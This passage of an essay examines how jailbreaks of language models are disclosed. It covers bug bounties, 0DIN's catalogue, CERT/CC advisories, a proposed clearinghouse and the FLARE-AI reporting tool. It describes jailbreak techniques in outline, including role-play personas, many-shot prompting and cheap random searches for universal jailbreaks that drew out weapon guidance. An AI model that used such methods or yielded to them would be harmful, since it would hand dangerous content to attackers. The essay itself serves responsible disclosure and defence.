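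Six of the seven developers gave CERT/CC no statement. The seventh, DeepSeek, called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in its system's architecture. CERT/CC's advisory records DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak but also lists it among the affected products. CERT/CC also claims that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but the advisory includes only DeepSeek's statement, so a customer reading it can't tell which companies fixed the problem.

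CERT/CC didn't print a complete prompt, but a persistent reader could probably have rebuilt both attacks from its short descriptions. Publishing those descriptions was easier to justify because CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low-severity on their own. The decision would have been much harder if the jailbreaks had produced reliable instructions for a biological weapon and six developers had still said nothing.

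### Where jailbreaks fit badly

When a jailbreak works on several developers' models, each developer has to repair its own. Software flaws can affect many companies too, but often because their products share a component such as Log4j, so one repair serves most of them. Suppose a jailbreak works on three hosted models. One developer blocks it in a week, another needs two months, and the third never replies. If the finder publishes after a week, attackers can use the jailbreak on the other two models, but if the finder waits for everyone, the third developer can postpone publication forever by doing nothing.

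It is also hard to tell whether a developer has fixed a jailbreak, since a reworded prompt may still work. The finder and the developer could avoid an argument by agreeing on a test at the start, such as a set of reworded prompts and a limit on how many may succeed. Without an agreed test, the developer may close the report while the finder still has a working attack.

However long an embargo lasts, downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay unfixed. Companies that host the model can add classifiers after a private report, but the finder still can't assume that the prompt will be safe to publish.

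### What the developers accept

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic had just announced an invitation-only trial of such a process. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run permanent programmes that pay for such reports, known as bounties.

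The table's information on the two bounties comes from OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The last two rows follow Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description of the situation in August 2026.

| Channel | What it accepts | Highest reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks from accepted applicants | $50,000 | No findings, under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
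| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks from accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only that the programme exists and that they take part, unless Anthropic permits more |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Cyber jailbreaks from anyone | None | The findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Disclosure programmes at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | No jailbreaks | None | Not applicable |

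Both companies test bounty submissions with questions about biology, so the bounties are narrower than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest when they describe them as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the predecessor of the current one, a single prompt had to get the model to answer all five questions without triggering moderation. A truly universal jailbreak would probably pass such a test, but one that worked only for chemical weapons would fail, however dangerous its answers were.

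Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a model protected by its latest classifiers. It grades their submissions with an internal rubric, at its sole discretion. Participants need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish what they submit.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because participants see the biology questions and learn how the safeguards work, and a leaked prompt could do serious harm before the company blocks it. But these reasons don't justify a permanent ban on revealing that a jailbreak existed, which model it worked on, and how long the company took to fix it. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once there is a patch. A jailbreak prompt may need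 to stay secret longer, because altered versions can still work after the fix, but there is no such reason to withhold the date and the name of the model.

The agreements also make it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. Researchers should settle this before they sign.

Anthropic's programme for Fable 5, launched in July after the dispute over the model, is much more open. Participants may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to government pressure, and the timing supports this explanation. But a company may also have good reason to be more secretive about biology, because a leak could contribute to harm that no patch would undo.

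People outside these programmes can still report jailbreaks to Anthropic. Its bounty for ordinary security flaws excludes jailbreaks, but the company asks people to email them to a separate address with enough detail to replicate the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to disclose a dangerous jailbreak safely. Those researchers do lack any assurance about what will happen after they send a report.

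### Why other companies exclude jailbreaks

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google's disclosure programme accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines. Google sends reports about forbidden content, which most jailbreaks produce, to other channels.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of Google's alternatives. Users can mark an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, but they get no acknowledgement and can't follow the report's progress. They can also fill in a legal form explaining why an answer breaks the law in their country, but Google warns that it may take no action. Neither channel lets a researcher explain a method that works for hundreds of requests.

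Google excludes jailbreaks because it thinks they need long-term work. If so, a 90-day deadline may be too short, and a company could pay for every new wording of an old trick for years without removing the weakness. But that is a poor reason not to provide a monitored inbox for reports.

SpaceXAI excludes problems with its models from its bounty and directs people to a safety email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he had no way of knowing whether anyone at the company had read the message or acted on it.

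Companies may also fear that a record of known dangers would help people sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who gave this warning in 2024, and they point to OpenAI as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it after a public backlash. But OpenAI runs one of the few channels that accept jailbreaks, so its example doesn't explain why other companies stay silent. Liability could also push a company to respond to reports, because a lawyer could tell a court that it had ignored a warning.

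### 0DIN and its public catalogue

Researchers can also sell a jailbreak to 0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024. Under terms updated on 2 October 2026, 0DIN pays between $500 and $15,000 for flaws in commonly used models. The researcher can first send a short summary, and 0DIN promises to reply within three working days with a likely price. If the two sides agree, 0DIN tries to contact the affected developer with an overview. The developer must opt in to receive the full report.

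0DIN also publishes a catalogue, but most of it is hidden. In August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones. Paying customers can see the hidden reports, often hundreds of days before publication.

Even the public entries leave out the most useful material. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Escalating Persona Cookbook" Tactic*, for example, describes a role-play attack in one sentence and lists 18 models, the subjects used for testing and two dates, which show that 0DIN published the entry eight months after the disclosure. Only customers get the full prompts, their variants and the signatures for detecting them. The entry also doesn't record how any developer responded or whether the attack still works.

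This arrangement keeps finished prompts away from casual readers while letting defenders buy them. It also gives 0DIN a commercial reason to keep reports hidden, since early access is part of what it sells. Customers may have a working attack long before the public hears of it, so the protection depends on how carefully 0DIN chooses its customers.

0DIN also sets a deadline for publishing flaws in applications, but not for flaws in the models they are built on. A company that responds to a report about an application gets at most 120 days before 0DIN publishes. 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model only when it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. This avoids releasing a working jailbreak just because a deadline has passed, but a developer who does nothing may never face publication.

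### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find and report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, where the jailbreak template described earlier came from. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. They have seen how companies respond to reports, but they would also benefit from better pay, more credit and greater freedom to publish.

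Gleave's experience suggests that reaching a developer is only part of the problem. FAR.AI has personal contacts at many developers, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act.

They ask developers for four changes now:

- NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers.
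- Developers should publish the rubric they use to judge severity, in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it. Ideally, a researcher could appeal to an independent expert, and the company would publish how often its leaders overruled one.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreak data and methods of repair with each other.

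The first change is the easiest to defend. It withholds information an attacker could use and releases what customers and officials need, a distinction many researchers already make in their own papers. But it would give little protection against attacks as simple as many-shot jailbreaking.

A fully public rubric also has drawbacks. If it listed the exact biology questions, participants could look for a jailbreak that worked on those questions and little else, and attackers could learn which information the company considers most dangerous. A developer could instead publish the criteria and keep the questions secret, and an expert could still judge whether a particular answer was serious.

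Anthropic and OpenAI had partly met the demand for permanent channels before the essay appeared in August. Anthropic's bounty was already ongoing in March, and OpenAI announced a permanent version of its own on 9 July. Neither covers as wide a range of subjects as Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

### Sharing between developers

The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. This could fix one problem with the NDAs, since a company that receives a report can pass it on to other members even when the researcher isn't allowed to.

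Outsiders can't tell how often developers share jailbreak reports with competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they do, though private exchanges might leave no public trace. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies in the Forum to publish how much they use its sharing agreement. A yearly count of the jailbreaks each member sent and received would show whether the agreement works, without revealing anything about the attacks. The agreement also doesn't cover developers outside the Forum.

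### A clearinghouse, and who would pay for it

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over most of the process. It would check who was reporting, grade the jailbreak against a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and agree on an embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay them a reward, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how quickly its developer fixed them.

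Participating developers would fund the rewards. Developers with the weakest safeguards could owe the most, so they would have the strongest reason not to participate. For example, Timm and colleagues used random attacks to find 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at a cost of less than $4,000. If a clearinghouse paid Anthropic's top rate of $35,000 for each one, SpaceXAI would owe $2.2 million.

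The clearinghouse could avoid this by paying only for new techniques, as Anthropic does, or by basing the reward on how hard a jailbreak was to find. It could also charge developers a fixed fee based on their number of users, so that no developer would save money by having fewer jailbreaks on record, but it would still depend on the companies it graded. Public money would make it more independent, and there is a precedent, since the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsors the CERT Coordination Center's advisories.

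### Who would see the prompts

Each additional person who receives a working prompt could leak it. A clearinghouse that notified ten developers, two government agencies and a few outside experts might give dozens of people access. Its archive would also be an attractive target, because it would contain attacks that nobody had blocked yet.

The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by giving biologists only the answers, officials only the rating and test results, and each developer only the prompts that work on its own models. It would need every developer's permission to test which prompts work on their models, and developers might hesitate to agree, especially if the resulting statistics made them look bad.

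Sending a prompt to competing developers also risks giving one company's employees a working attack on a rival's product. If one developer fixes its model in a week and another takes two months, the attack still works on the second model for most of that time. Software companies face the same problem when a vulnerability is under embargo. They rely on contracts, and on each company knowing that it may be the slow one next time.

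### If a developer does nothing

Project Zero's deadline works because Project Zero will publish the details of a flaw that is still unfixed when the deadline passes. A clearinghouse could hardly do the same with a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, because the public would bear most of the harm. A developer that expected the clearinghouse to back down could safely ignore its deadline.

Publication would have to put pressure on the company without helping attackers. When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse could announce the model's name, the date of the report, the type of harm, and the success rate in a new test. Business customers could then demand a fix or choose another product. Attackers would learn that the model had a weakness, but they could already have learned that about a model like Grok 4.5 from published test results. They would learn more from an announcement about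 a model with a good reputation, so the clearinghouse might reasonably give its developer more time before publishing.

None of this would influence a company that didn't care about its reputation for safety. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a clearinghouse could provide the basis for mandatory repair deadlines, but only a government could impose them. The law would need to define what counts as a repair, or companies could meet the deadline by blocking a single sentence from the reported jailbreak.

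### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free web form released on 1 July 2026, does part of a clearinghouse's work by producing one standard report that it can send to several organisations. Its developers, from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

They designed it after finding that existing reporting systems were inconvenient. Of the 12 that Longpre and colleagues compared, only three allowed anonymous reports. Forms had between seven and 53 fields, and most asked only for a model's name, although developers also need to know its version and whether the person used it through a website, an app or another company's product. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately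 could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields, showing only those that apply. It then suggests recipients based on the user's answers. By default it stores nothing on its servers, which avoids creating an archive of unfixed attacks. Users can download the report and send it themselves.

One of the places FLARE-AI sends reports is the system that CERT/CC uses to manage disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts at CERT/CC will review the reports and, if they see a need, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This is close to the notification and embargo that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. FLARE-AI doesn't grade reports or pay for them, and developers aren't obliged to respond.

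The tool was also still a demonstration at launch and sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Security researchers tested early versions using flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

Sending one report to many places also increases the harm a mistake can do. The suggested recipients can include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive. Anyone reporting a working jailbreak should check the recipient list before sending the report, and include the prompt only in copies that go to someone who can fix the problem.

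### Legal protection for testers

Looking for a jailbreak usually breaks the developer's rules. In 2024 Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith.

The following year, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy, extended the argument from legal protection to the whole process of reporting. It identified three obstacles: researchers had no culture of reporting AI flaws, few ways to report them, and no legal protection if they tested from outside a company. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, described the paper as a call for developers to invest in the needs of independent researchers. The paper's proposals included standard reports, disclosure programmes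 at AI companies, and a shared system for passing reports on. In return for protection, testers would avoid harming real users, respect privacy, and give developers a chance to fix a flaw before publishing it. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounties, supported the paper (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*).

The practical proposals have made more progress than the legal one. FLARE-AI provides a standard report and the beginnings of a shared system, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have permanent bounties. But a tester who works outside those bounties still has little legal protection. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules of its security bounty, and it decides who has acted in good faith. Since that bounty excludes jailbreaks, the promise may not cover someone who reports a jailbreak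 to the email address the company provides. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to its policy.

A wider promise would carry some risk, because a criminal caught by the company could claim to be a researcher. Requiring testers to register beforehand would make that harder, but it would exclude people who discover a jailbreak by accident. A company could protect them too if they reported it promptly and stopped once they had enough evidence. Anthropic's security bounty already tells testers to do only what is needed to prove that a flaw exists.

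No company can exempt a tester from criminal law. In some places, possessing images of child sexual abuse is illegal even as evidence that a model produced them, and sending them to the developer may be a further offence. FLARE-AI therefore asks at the start whether a report involves such material and, if so, refers the user to the authorities instead of accepting the report.
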